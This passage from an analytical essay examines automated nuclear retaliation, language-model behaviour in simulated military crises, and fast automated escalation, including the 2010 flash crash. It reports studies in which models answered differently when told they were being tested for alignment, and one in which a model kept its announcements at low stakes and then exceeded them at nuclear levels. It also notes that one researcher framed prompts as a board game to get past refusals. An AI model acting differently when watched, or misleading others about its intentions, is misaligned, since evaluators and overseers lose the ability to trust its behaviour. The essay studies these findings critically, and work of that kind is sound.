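| A machine decides, but its owner switches it off once the target complies | 52% | 10% | 42 points | 2.4 |

In the second row, the danger rises for everyone, but the target has no more reason to comply than before. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down. The model supports this only if backing down makes the accident less likely, as in the third row.

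In the Estonian scenario, Russia would have good reason to leave the machine on after NATO complied, to prevent a later attempt to free the country. NATO would want proof that Russia had switched it off, which would be as hard to provide as the earlier proof that it was on. Automation therefore makes the promise that must accompany a threat harder to keep and to check.

A perfectly reliable machine would also produce the gap in the third row, because it would never fire at a target that complied. Better engineering would therefore make coercion more effective as well as safer. A government whose software has a reputation for errors gains little from the errors themselves, and its own population shares the risk.

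The model does not explain why the public in Study 1 became less willing to cross the line. Perhaps they thought mainly about what would happen if NATO attacked, and considered accidents only when a question raised them. Or they may have assumed that the danger would end if NATO stayed out. Schwartz and Horowitz report that people who found the threat more credible were less willing to cross the line, which fits either explanation. Researchers could settle the matter with an experiment that tells some participants that Russia would switch the system off and others that it would not.

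The MPs' responses are puzzling because, on average, their estimates of p were the same for both threats and their estimates of f did not differ significantly, so the model predicts no change in what they would do. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations but tested neither. One is that MPs were less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a person believes in God to avoid even a small chance of eternal damnation.

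In the model, uncertainty about p does not by itself change the expected loss. The loss is the same for an MP who is confident that p is 39 per cent and one who thinks it could be anything from 9 to 69 per cent, with an average of 39. The second MP would be more inclined to back down only if she dislikes the uncertainty itself. Pascal's wager is an awkward comparison, because Pascal's believer escapes damnation entirely, while a country that complies still faces f. If MPs were as unsure about f as about p, backing down would not spare them the uncertainty.

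The other explanation is that MPs thought they could more easily justify to voters why they backed down if they could point to an unprecedented machine. In the model, this lowers b. Suppose that C is 100 and the gap is 30 points, so that an MP complies if b is below 30. An MP whose b is 35 would defy the ordinary threat. If using the machine as an excuse lowered her b to 28, she would comply, even though her estimate of the danger had not changed. Johnson makes the related point that stepping back may damage a leader's reputation less if the risk comes from something outside either side's control, because the crisis is then less of a test of wills.

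This second explanation fits the MPs' answers better than the first. If it is correct, an automated threat works best on politicians who were already looking for a way out and may have little effect on those determined to fight.

### When a government might delegate

Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the temptation to delegate depends mainly on how confident a state is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. A government with submarines that nobody can find has time to think after an attack, so it gains little from speed and has no good reason to risk errors. But if a government fears losing its leaders and missiles within minutes, it may prefer an unreliable means of retaliation to none. He therefore expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted.

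The type of government may also matter. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, who might disobey an order to launch or might turn their weapons on the regime, and automation lets them rely on fewer people. But autocrats also want to keep power themselves. Horowitz recognises that this could make them reluctant to give any of it to a machine, though he expects their distrust of people to outweigh that reluctance.

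He also gives reasons to expect restraint. Leaders generally dislike limiting their own options when escalation is possible, and armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control. The danger may be greatest while a technology is new, when people tend to expect too much of it. After some failures, they may trust it too little.

The history of Perimeter fits Horowitz's argument, since Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them. The American decision not to build an equivalent also fits, but two cases are a weak test, and the American fear of accidents might have been decisive regardless of the state of the submarines. Horowitz calls whether his argument holds an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer.

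His argument also explains only one of the two motives for delegation. A government may automate its forces because it fears that it could not retaliate, or because it wants a rival to give way over something like Estonia. In the survey experiments, Russia had a large arsenal and automated for the second reason. Confidence in its second-strike forces would not remove that motive, because its threat was hard to believe when both sides could retaliate. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states strengthen their second-strike forces, but they say this would reduce the incentive to automate "at least for defensive purposes". They expect the coercive motive to be strongest in a state that is losing a conventional war, though they think most leaders would find automation too extreme.

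### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system of its own because new weapons were reducing the time its leaders would have for responding to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles reduced this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes. Hard-to-detect cruise missiles could also destroy parts of the command system before anyone knew an attack had begun.

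Lowther and McGiffin considered three other ways to deal with the shrinking time to respond to an attack. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could deploy missiles close to its rivals, so that they would face the same time pressure and perhaps agree to arms control. The automated system was the fourth option. The president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces. This would go further than Perimeter, which left the choice of response to an officer. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button, although Lowther and McGiffin said that their main concern was the shrinking time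 rather than any particular solution.

Lowther and McGiffin described the system in more detail about five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the earlier choice that best matched the attack under way. This could help a president who might have less than ten minutes to decide and who, they say, doesn't take part in the regular exercises. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary, hoping to encourage restraint.

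To prevent errors, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before the system passed on an assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed. If three programs each raised a false alarm once in 1,000 nights and their errors were independent, all three would do so together only once in a billion nights. But if they shared a faulty sensor, they could all raise false alarms together about as often as one of them does alone. The safeguard also weakens the threat, because an attacker who destroyed some of the sensors or fed them false signals might make the programs disagree, which would return the decision to people just when the automatic mode was meant to operate.

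In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) rejected the premise that the threat had changed much. Over a long distance, he argued, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so gives leaders more warning, even if they can't tell where it will land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo, earlier called Status-6, could hit a port but not the headquarters of American nuclear forces in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could threaten Washington with little warning, but that had been true for decades. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, where a surprise attack on the mainland would not destroy them.

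He also doubted that a machine could handle the data it would receive in a war. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that was the world's best Go player, and O'Brien replied that Go players always know where the pieces are. In a crisis, an adversary would feed false information to American sensors, and fighting would destroy some of those sensors and the networks that carry their data. A machine that acted without accounting for these problems could start a war by mistake, while one that waited for better data would lose the speed it was built to provide.

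O'Brien did see a use for automation earlier in the process. In 1962, American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the crisis, so American commanders planned an invasion without knowing what the pictures showed. Software that matched the photographs in time could have given Washington a strong reason for caution.

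Reiner and Wehsener also looked for uses of AI other than deciding to launch. They used public sources to identify 99 of the systems that make up American nuclear command and control. Specialists they interviewed thought about 39 per cent of these could plausibly use deep learning, mostly for communications and signal processing. Reiner and Wehsener warned that small errors in many such systems might add up as information passed from one to the next.

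The two sides of this debate disagree most about how much a dead hand would add to deterrence. An attacker already has good reason to believe the United States would want to retaliate for a nuclear attack on its cities, so a dead hand would matter only if American forces might otherwise be unable to retaliate. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one submarine would survive and receive an order to fire. Even a perfect dead hand could raise this by only five points, and a real one would add some risk of launching when there had been no attack. Lowther and McGiffin would put the chance below 95 per cent, mainly because they fear that the order would never be given or would not get through.

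O'Brien proposed cheaper ways to deal with that fear, including mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft and letters of last resort. British prime ministers already write such letters to tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Like Perimeter, the letters leave the final act to an officer cut off from his leaders, but no sensor or program determines when his authority begins. The letters are secret, so an attacker has to allow for orders to retaliate.

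## How language models decide and predict in simulated crises

The dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would carry out choices a president had made in advance. If B's cabinet instead asked a language model how to respond to the destroyer's shot, the answer would depend partly on the wording of the question and partly on chance. A's government would have to predict both that answer and what the cabinet would do with it. B's officials would want to know whether asking again would have produced a different answer.

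### How the tests work

Researchers study how language models make decisions in a crisis by giving them a written scenario and a list of possible moves. The model plays a leader or an adviser and picks a move, and the researchers score each move by how far it escalates. They repeat the test because the same model can answer the same question differently. Much of this variation depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely next word.

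Rivera and colleagues built an influential early simulation in 2024, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Each day for 14 days, eight imaginary countries, all played by the same model, chose from 27 actions. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for moves such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models tested this way escalated, sometimes suddenly, with no pattern that would have made the timing predictable. The model that escalated most was the only one its developers had not trained further on people's ratings of its answers.

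That design had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 107 national security experts, who formed 21 teams advising a US president. In the scenario, an American carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the teams had 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams and their discussions. There was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 13 of the actions, and the same was true of eight actions for GPT-4. With only 21 human teams, however, the comparison could miss sizeable differences.

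Lamparth and colleagues also ran games in which the briefing listed the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. With these priorities added, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats in about 17 more games out of every 100. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it less often ordered crews to hold fire. Both models may have put protecting American lives ahead of avoiding escalation, which is a defensible reading of the instructions, but an official who added a line about avoiding escalation would probably have hoped for more restraint.

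### Whether a model repeats its advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of consistency. Two international security specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which real country was making the decision. The escalation scenarios offered five options: doing nothing forceful, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using them. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

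Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 25 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for 72 per cent. Some of the disagreement was minor, such as threatening conventional force in one run and using it in another. But for 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for 11 per cent its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all. DeepSeek was among the models that chose nuclear options most often, but 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts where it gave a non-nuclear answer in at least one other run.

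Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and chose no escalation most often (58 per cent of answers), but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent. Such rare advice is hard to anticipate. If a model would recommend a nuclear strike 2 per cent of the time in a particular crisis, officials who asked it five times would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. They would need to ask it 149 times for a 95 per cent chance. A rival testing its own copy of the model would have the same difficulty, and would also have to guess what the officials had typed.

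Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with these figures. Experts disagree with one another, as the Israeli politicians did about what counted as a convincing signal, and five runs of a model may be more like five advisers than one adviser asked five times. But a minister who asks a model once sees a single confident answer, without the disagreement that consulting five people can reveal. The tests ran at a temperature of 1, and a lower setting would probably have produced more agreement between runs.

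### What changes the advice

Four studies show that a model's tendencies change with the test conditions, so users cannot learn them just by running the same test many times. Elbaum and Panter adapted Rivera's game for one small model, Mistral-7B, and varied the model's temperature and instructions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) varied the language. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) added one sentence to a question about starting a war. Jensen and colleagues varied the country and the description of the stakes.

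| What the researchers changed | Models | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from 1 to 0.01 | 1 | Average escalation score fell from 6.4 to 3.3 | Elbaum and Panter |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation first | 1 | Average escalation score fell from 6.4 to 2.8 | Elbaum and Panter |
| Language of reasoning, from English to Japanese | 1 | Nuclear launches fell from 93% to 37% | Touchent |
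| A sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values | 20 | Willingness to start a war fell from 21 to 7 out of 100 | Chupilkin |
| Country advised, from North Korea to the United States | 8 | Nuclear threats or use fell from 31% to 10% of answers | Jensen and colleagues |
| Sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a strategic nuclear strike | 8 | Nuclear threats or use rose by 4 to 8 points in three models, with no significant change in the others | Jensen and colleagues |

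The changes in the first two rows help a model's own users, who can make them without technical training. Lowering the temperature also narrowed the range of scores from roughly 1–12 to 1–5. But the opponent cannot see the temperature or the instructions. Elbaum and Panter ran each setting only ten times, on a model they chose because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They also did not measure whether the imaginary countries achieved their aims. An instruction that stops a model from recommending a needless attack might also stop it from recommending a warning that would have prevented an attack.

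In Touchent's test, a model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. When the country was going to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Its reasoning in Japanese often included moral concerns about killing millions of people.

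The 93 and 37 per cent in the table come from a follow-up in which the prompt stayed in English but also told the model which language to reason in. Telling it to reason entirely in English more than doubled the launch rate, from 40 to 93 per cent, although it had presumably been reasoning in English already. This seemingly harmless instruction therefore affected the launch rate about as much as the change of language did. Switching from English to another language does not always lower the launch rate. In the same scenario, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of runs in English, 13 per cent in Japanese and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. An intelligence service that tests a rival's model in the service's own language could therefore badly misjudge the advice the rival receives.

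Tests can also mislead because models may answer differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than those in the other studies here. Each model rated its willingness to launch a full-scale war under 32 combinations of likely success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. All 20 became less willing when the prompt said this was a test of alignment with human values. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average rating fell from 27 to almost zero.

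The cue also changed which fact had the largest effect on the answer. This was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the cue, but civilian deaths for 12 of them with it. The change came mainly from the models giving less weight to success, and there is only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilian deaths. An inspector who announced such a test could therefore misjudge what would lead the model to recommend war. The models may have taken the cue's mention of human values as a hint about what to consider, so the result doesn't show that they were deceiving anyone. Chupilkin notes that the design cannot separate the effect of "tested" from that of "human values".

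The country effect is easier to defend, since real states have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues looked closely at a sample of answers and found that a quarter of those given for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An opponent who knew the doctrine could partly predict such advice. Still, patterns from one test may not hold in the next. An earlier benchmark of broader foreign policy decisions, summarised in CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, found that models recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for Russia and China. In the newer nuclear scenarios, the United States had the lowest rate of nuclear options of all nine countries. Both the models and the questions had changed, so either could explain the reversal.

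### Models as opponents in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examined how models deal with a rival that remembers their earlier moves, which a single question cannot show. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

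On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. There were 30 options, scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. Both sides moved at the same time, and whichever escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between their scores. A side won by building a large enough lead or by being ahead when time ran out.

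At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, and the mildest move any model made, pulling forces back to where they had started, accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that models may treat any concession as fatal to their reputation. The rules offer a simpler explanation for some of this behaviour, because a concession gave up territory, territory decided the winner, and the score did not count dead civilians. The games are poor evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government, but more useful for studying whether models do what they said they would and interpret one another correctly.

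### What the models announced and what they did

Claude's actions matched its announcements 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 75 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. GPT-5.2 fell short of its announcements more often than it exceeded them, while Gemini did both about equally often. Claude kept to its announcements in 84 per cent of its milder moves, but went further than announced in 70 per cent of moves scored between 200 and 500, and in 60 per cent of those above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy in which Claude built trust when little was at stake and then exploited it. Its rivals didn't adapt, although they could see the record of its past moves.

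The scoring makes this pattern look clearer than it was. An action counted as a match if it came within 50 points of the announcement. Large military exercises scored 40 and a full-scale assault scored 80, so announcing exercises and then invading would have counted as a match. The mildest moves scored too low to exceed an announcement by 50 points, unless the model had announced a concession, so the scoring guaranteed some difference between low and high levels. Claude's record at the nuclear levels is still striking, but its apparent reliability at low stakes is partly a result of the scoring method.

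Payne also concludes that threats usually failed. Rivals de-escalated after 27 per cent of 285 explicit conditional threats and after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. But the paper doesn't report how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so these figures don't show whether the threats helped or backfired. If rivals did so 10 per cent of the time, for example, the threats helped.

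Signals also worked differently in these games than in real crises. According to the detailed account of a turn, neither side saw the other's announcement until both had acted, so an announcement could build or damage a reputation but couldn't change what the rival did that turn. A real government that puts its bombers on alert expects the other side to notice before deciding what to do.

### How well they predicted one another

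Claude's forecasts missed its rivals' moves by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its rivals showed, and Gemini tended to predict less. These averages are hard to interpret because the escalation scale is uneven. Near the bottom, 85 points separates economic sanctions from all-out conventional war, but near the top it is less than the gap between threatening an enemy's cities and issuing a final warning.

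Severe underestimates, by 200 points or more, made up only 6 to 11 per cent of forecasts, but a single one could decide a game. In one standoff that would end on turn 12, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve and forecast a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty warnings might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat.

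### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more than the other models' when a game had a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with deadlines. The median of its highest move in each game rose from 175 (deploying tactical nuclear weapons) to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning). It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude escalated about as far in both kinds of game, but it won all six of its open-ended games against other models and only two of six with deadlines, where its rival GPT-5.2 escalated further than before.

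It is less certain that the deadlines caused this because, as Payne acknowledges, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. The open-ended scenarios concerned an alliance under strain and a shift in the balance of power. In one of the deadline scenarios, the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders. The best evidence that the deadlines mattered is a scenario about mining rights, where nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons there too, reasoning on the last turn that the alternative was certain defeat. But that scenario also awarded everything to whoever was ahead at the end, which the open-ended ones did not. Running the same story with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline was the cause.

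GPT-5.2 also appears in Touchent's study, where it launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every scenario and language, even when it was already winning. This is the opposite of what its open-ended games with Claude would lead one to expect. Touchent asked for a decision in a final round, as in a game about to reach its deadline, but also ruled out retaliation and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. Knowing which model a rival uses therefore helps little without knowing how the rival describes the situation to it.

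### The accident rule

Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose a move at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with a move up to three steps higher. The chance depended on the risk of miscalculation the model had reported. The simulation revealed the accident only to the side whose move had changed, and the rival saw only the more aggressive move.

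Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began with an accident, after GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario that rewarded striking first. In the game with the tactical strikes, GPT-5.2 chose exactly what it had announced but was recorded as going far beyond it. If the honesty figures treat other accidents the same way, they exaggerate how much the models deceived one another.

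No model told its rival that an escalation had been a mistake, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so. Some planned to benefit from looking reckless. Rivals took the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to attribute other people's behaviour to their character instead of their circumstances. That judgement seems too harsh, since a rival that assumed intent was usually right: the models had chosen more than four-fifths of the nuclear-level moves.

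### Asking a model what the opponent will do

Governments might also use models to play the other side. People sometimes call using models this way to learn about future crises "synthetic foresight". Human experts are scarce and can play only a few games, while models can play thousands. Payne argues that such games could test deterrence arrangements and alliance commitments, provided that researchers first establish where models do and don't reason like people.

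*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a crisis simulation run by George Mason University's National Security Institute in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against an off-the-shelf system, which Wolfe identifies as ChatGPT 4.0, in the role of Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions and priorities, and the model had to produce one national decision each turn.

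When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. These moves split the allies between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. The attachés found the model's preference for ambiguous, deniable moves realistic.

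Specialists on Russia who reviewed the game thought the model was too logical and measured. They expected the Kremlin to swing between restraint and sudden, disproportionate displays of force, but the model escalated in even steps, made no nuclear threats, and never contacted another head of state directly. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

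Wolfe gives two likely reasons for the model's caution: it had learned from a great deal of written analysis, which tends towards reasoned consensus, and the prompt penalised escalation. The prompt may explain a good deal, because the models in Payne's games, where escalation won territory, showed little restraint. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on earlier American attempts to replace human players with computer models, which led to more "rational" play and also more use of nuclear weapons. An overly rational simulated opponent may be either too timid or too ready to use nuclear weapons, depending on what its designers reward.

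A better description of the leader might help. Wolfe recommends giving the model a profile of the leader's appetite for risk and sensitivity to humiliation. Lamparth and colleagues found that older models hardly responded to such descriptions. The simulated teams behaved much the same whether the players were described as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, and their discussions were so agreeable that the researchers call them a "farcical harmony". Payne's newer models did follow the descriptions they were given. A briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic, and models playing him talked about unpredictability as a tool. But the people who wrote the briefing had to judge before the game began whether it resembled the real leader.

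Running more games cannot correct a model's judgement of how an opponent would behave. Suppose a model playing Russia backs down in 800 of 1,000 games. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, but it applies only to how often the model backs down under that prompt. The real government might do so half the time or never. The model could also make the same mistake in all 1,000 games, whereas five human experts would at least have argued about it. Comparing the model's choices with past crises is a weak check, because its training data probably includes how they ended. Scoring its forecasts of a rival's moves in ordinary disputes would be a slower but fairer test.

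For now, the evidence supports using simulated opponents to find possibilities that planners have overlooked, such as the false legal claim the model invented to justify the Russian presence near Svalbard, but not to estimate how likely an outcome is.

### When both sides consult similar models

If A and B bought advice from the same company, each could run its own copy of the model to see what advice the other was getting. This might make crises easier to understand, but each would need to know the other's prompt, language and secret intelligence. The copies would also be advising different countries, and the choice of country made a large difference in the tests by Jensen and colleagues.

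Two copies of the same model don't necessarily predict each other's behavior well. When Claude played itself in Payne's tournament, one copy was close to defeat by turn 5. Two turns later it threatened its opponent's cities, while the opponent threatened only military forces, and the copy that had been losing won. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon, while Gemini against itself reached the nuclear level on the first turn. These games show that matches between copies of the same model can turn out very differently, but there was only one game per model and each used a different scenario, so they don't show which model makes the safest pair.

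Shared mistakes are a more general concern. Suppose two governments follow the advice of unrelated models, each of which wrongly recommends putting nuclear forces on alert in 10 per cent of crises. If the errors are independent, both sides go on alert by mistake in 1 per cent of crises, and at least one side does in 19 per cent. If both governments instead use one model that has the same error rate and errs in the same crises for each of them, mistaken alerts occur in only 10 per cent of crises, but both sides go on alert every time. The shared model is worse if one side's alert would normally leave the other calm, but it may be better if a single alert would provoke the other side anyway.

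Using models from different developers doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. Jensen and colleagues found significant differences on escalation between 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models, but no significant differences between any pair on whether a country should build nuclear weapons, where nearly every answer was no. Models from the same country don't necessarily share errors either. DeepSeek and GLM, both Chinese, gave the most similar answers on escalation and often chose nuclear options, while ERNIE, also Chinese, chose them least often.

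### Advisers are not players

One reasonable objection to these simulations is that governments do not plan to let models fight each other. Payne's games did not include allies who called, generals who refused, or ministers who asked for more time. Real leaders would weigh a model's advice alongside other advice, and participants in the Carnegie workshop on Taiwan wanted to question the machine before relying on it. Each government's system would also have its own instructions and documents, so Jensen and colleagues say each system needs separate testing.

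Menus of fixed answers also force models to make choices that an adviser would not have to make. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models picked it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. The 40 alternatives that the models proposed often combined existing options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one included anything nuclear. Elbaum and Panter conclude from their own results that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, because officials will use them anyway and can restrain them with simple instructions.

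A common argument, which Shanahan makes about nuclear command, is that advice can shape a decision even when people formally make it. In the benchmark, nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of escalation answers, depending on the model, and Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest such threats so readily could make them seem normal. That is plausible but untested, and a tool that often suggests threats could still reduce the number leaders make. For example, if a tool suggested a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of crises and leaders accepted one suggestion in ten, they would make a threat in 2 per cent of crises. Without the tool, the same leaders might think of a threat in 5 per cent of crises and make it in half of those, or 2.5 per cent of all crises.

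The reply is stronger for some findings than for others. How often a model uses nuclear weapons depends heavily on the rules of the game, and is weak evidence of what a cabinet would do. But a cabinet's adviser who consults a model also has to word the question in some language, with or without a deadline, and will usually ask it only once. Studies have found that these choices can change the model's answer, which would affect any user, whoever makes the final decision. These findings also give an opponent good reason to doubt that it can predict the advice by testing a copy of the model.

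It is unknown how much of that uncertainty would remain after the cabinet's own discussion. Researchers could test this by giving a model to some teams of officials but not to others, and asking a rival team to predict what each would do. If the rival predicted both kinds of team equally well, the model's inconsistency would matter much less to deterrence than these experiments suggest.

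## How fast automated responses can escalate a crisis

B's cabinet could read a language model's advice, argue about it and ask again, but an air-defence system or a program that blocks cyberattacks can act on its own output at once. If the other side's software reacts just as quickly, the two systems can exchange many moves before either government hears about the first move.

### A simple reaction model

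Suppose the navies of countries A and B each program their patrol drones to answer an approach by sending 1.2 times as many drones as the other side just sent. If B sends 10, A answers with 12 and B with about 14, and by the thirteenth reply the number has reached 107. Neither navy wants a large confrontation, and the officers who wrote each rule could defend it as a modest way to discourage probing. The numbers would grow just as fast if both sides meant only to match each other but their sensors overcounted by 20 per cent.

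After n replies, the level is the starting level times kⁿ, where k is the factor by which each side answers the other.

| Replies | Level if k = 1.2 | Level if k = 0.8 | Time at six hours a move | Time at one minute a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 6 hours | 1 minute |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 30 hours | 5 minutes |
| 13 | 10.7 | 0.05 | 3¼ days | 13 minutes |
| 30 | 237 | 0.001 | 7½ days | 30 minutes |

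At six hours a move, the exchange takes about three days to grow tenfold, which gives both cabinets time to meet several times. At one minute a move, the same growth takes 13 minutes. If a human review lasted half an hour, the rules would require 237 times the original force by the end of it, though the navies would probably run out of drones before then.

With a factor of 0.8, the exchange fades at either speed, and sooner with faster software. Speed therefore doesn't cause escalation by itself, but it removes the time people would need to notice that the factor is too high and lower it. RAND's lesson that fast autonomous systems can cause inadvertent escalation holds in this model only if the replies keep growing.

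Speed can still raise the factor indirectly. Software that must classify a radar track in one second has less data than software that can wait a minute, so it will overestimate threats more often if its designers programmed it to treat ambiguous tracks as hostile.

The two sides can respond by different factors. If A answers with 1.2 times B's move and B answers with 0.8 times A's, each pair of replies multiplies the level of escalation by 0.96, and the exchange slowly dies out. B can de-escalate alone, but it has to know roughly how A will react and accept that its weaker replies may look like a lack of resolve.

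### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets offer a well-documented case of programs escalating together. On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already down more than 4 per cent on the day when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the US regulators of futures and shares, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises at length.

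At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined human traders with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

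The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. In those few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, and the fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Soon the high-frequency programs were mostly passing contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in about 14 seconds but adding only about 200 to their holdings. By then, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of that morning's level.

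Selling a fixed share of the trading volume is normally cautious, because it stops one seller from swamping a quiet market, but it becomes dangerous when the selling itself creates the volume. In the reaction model, the factor exceeds 1 if each contract the program sells leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, since 9 per cent of 11 is about 1.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the three previous days. Their programs did not need to malfunction to have a different effect once a large seller was reacting to their trades and other buyers had become scarce.

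At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers began to return, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then rose, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. In *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, Gensler (2010), chairman of the futures regulator, called the pause a critical moment and asked whether it should have come earlier.

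A second crisis followed in individual shares, and this time pauses made things worse. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop trading automatically when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but so many withdrew together that some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

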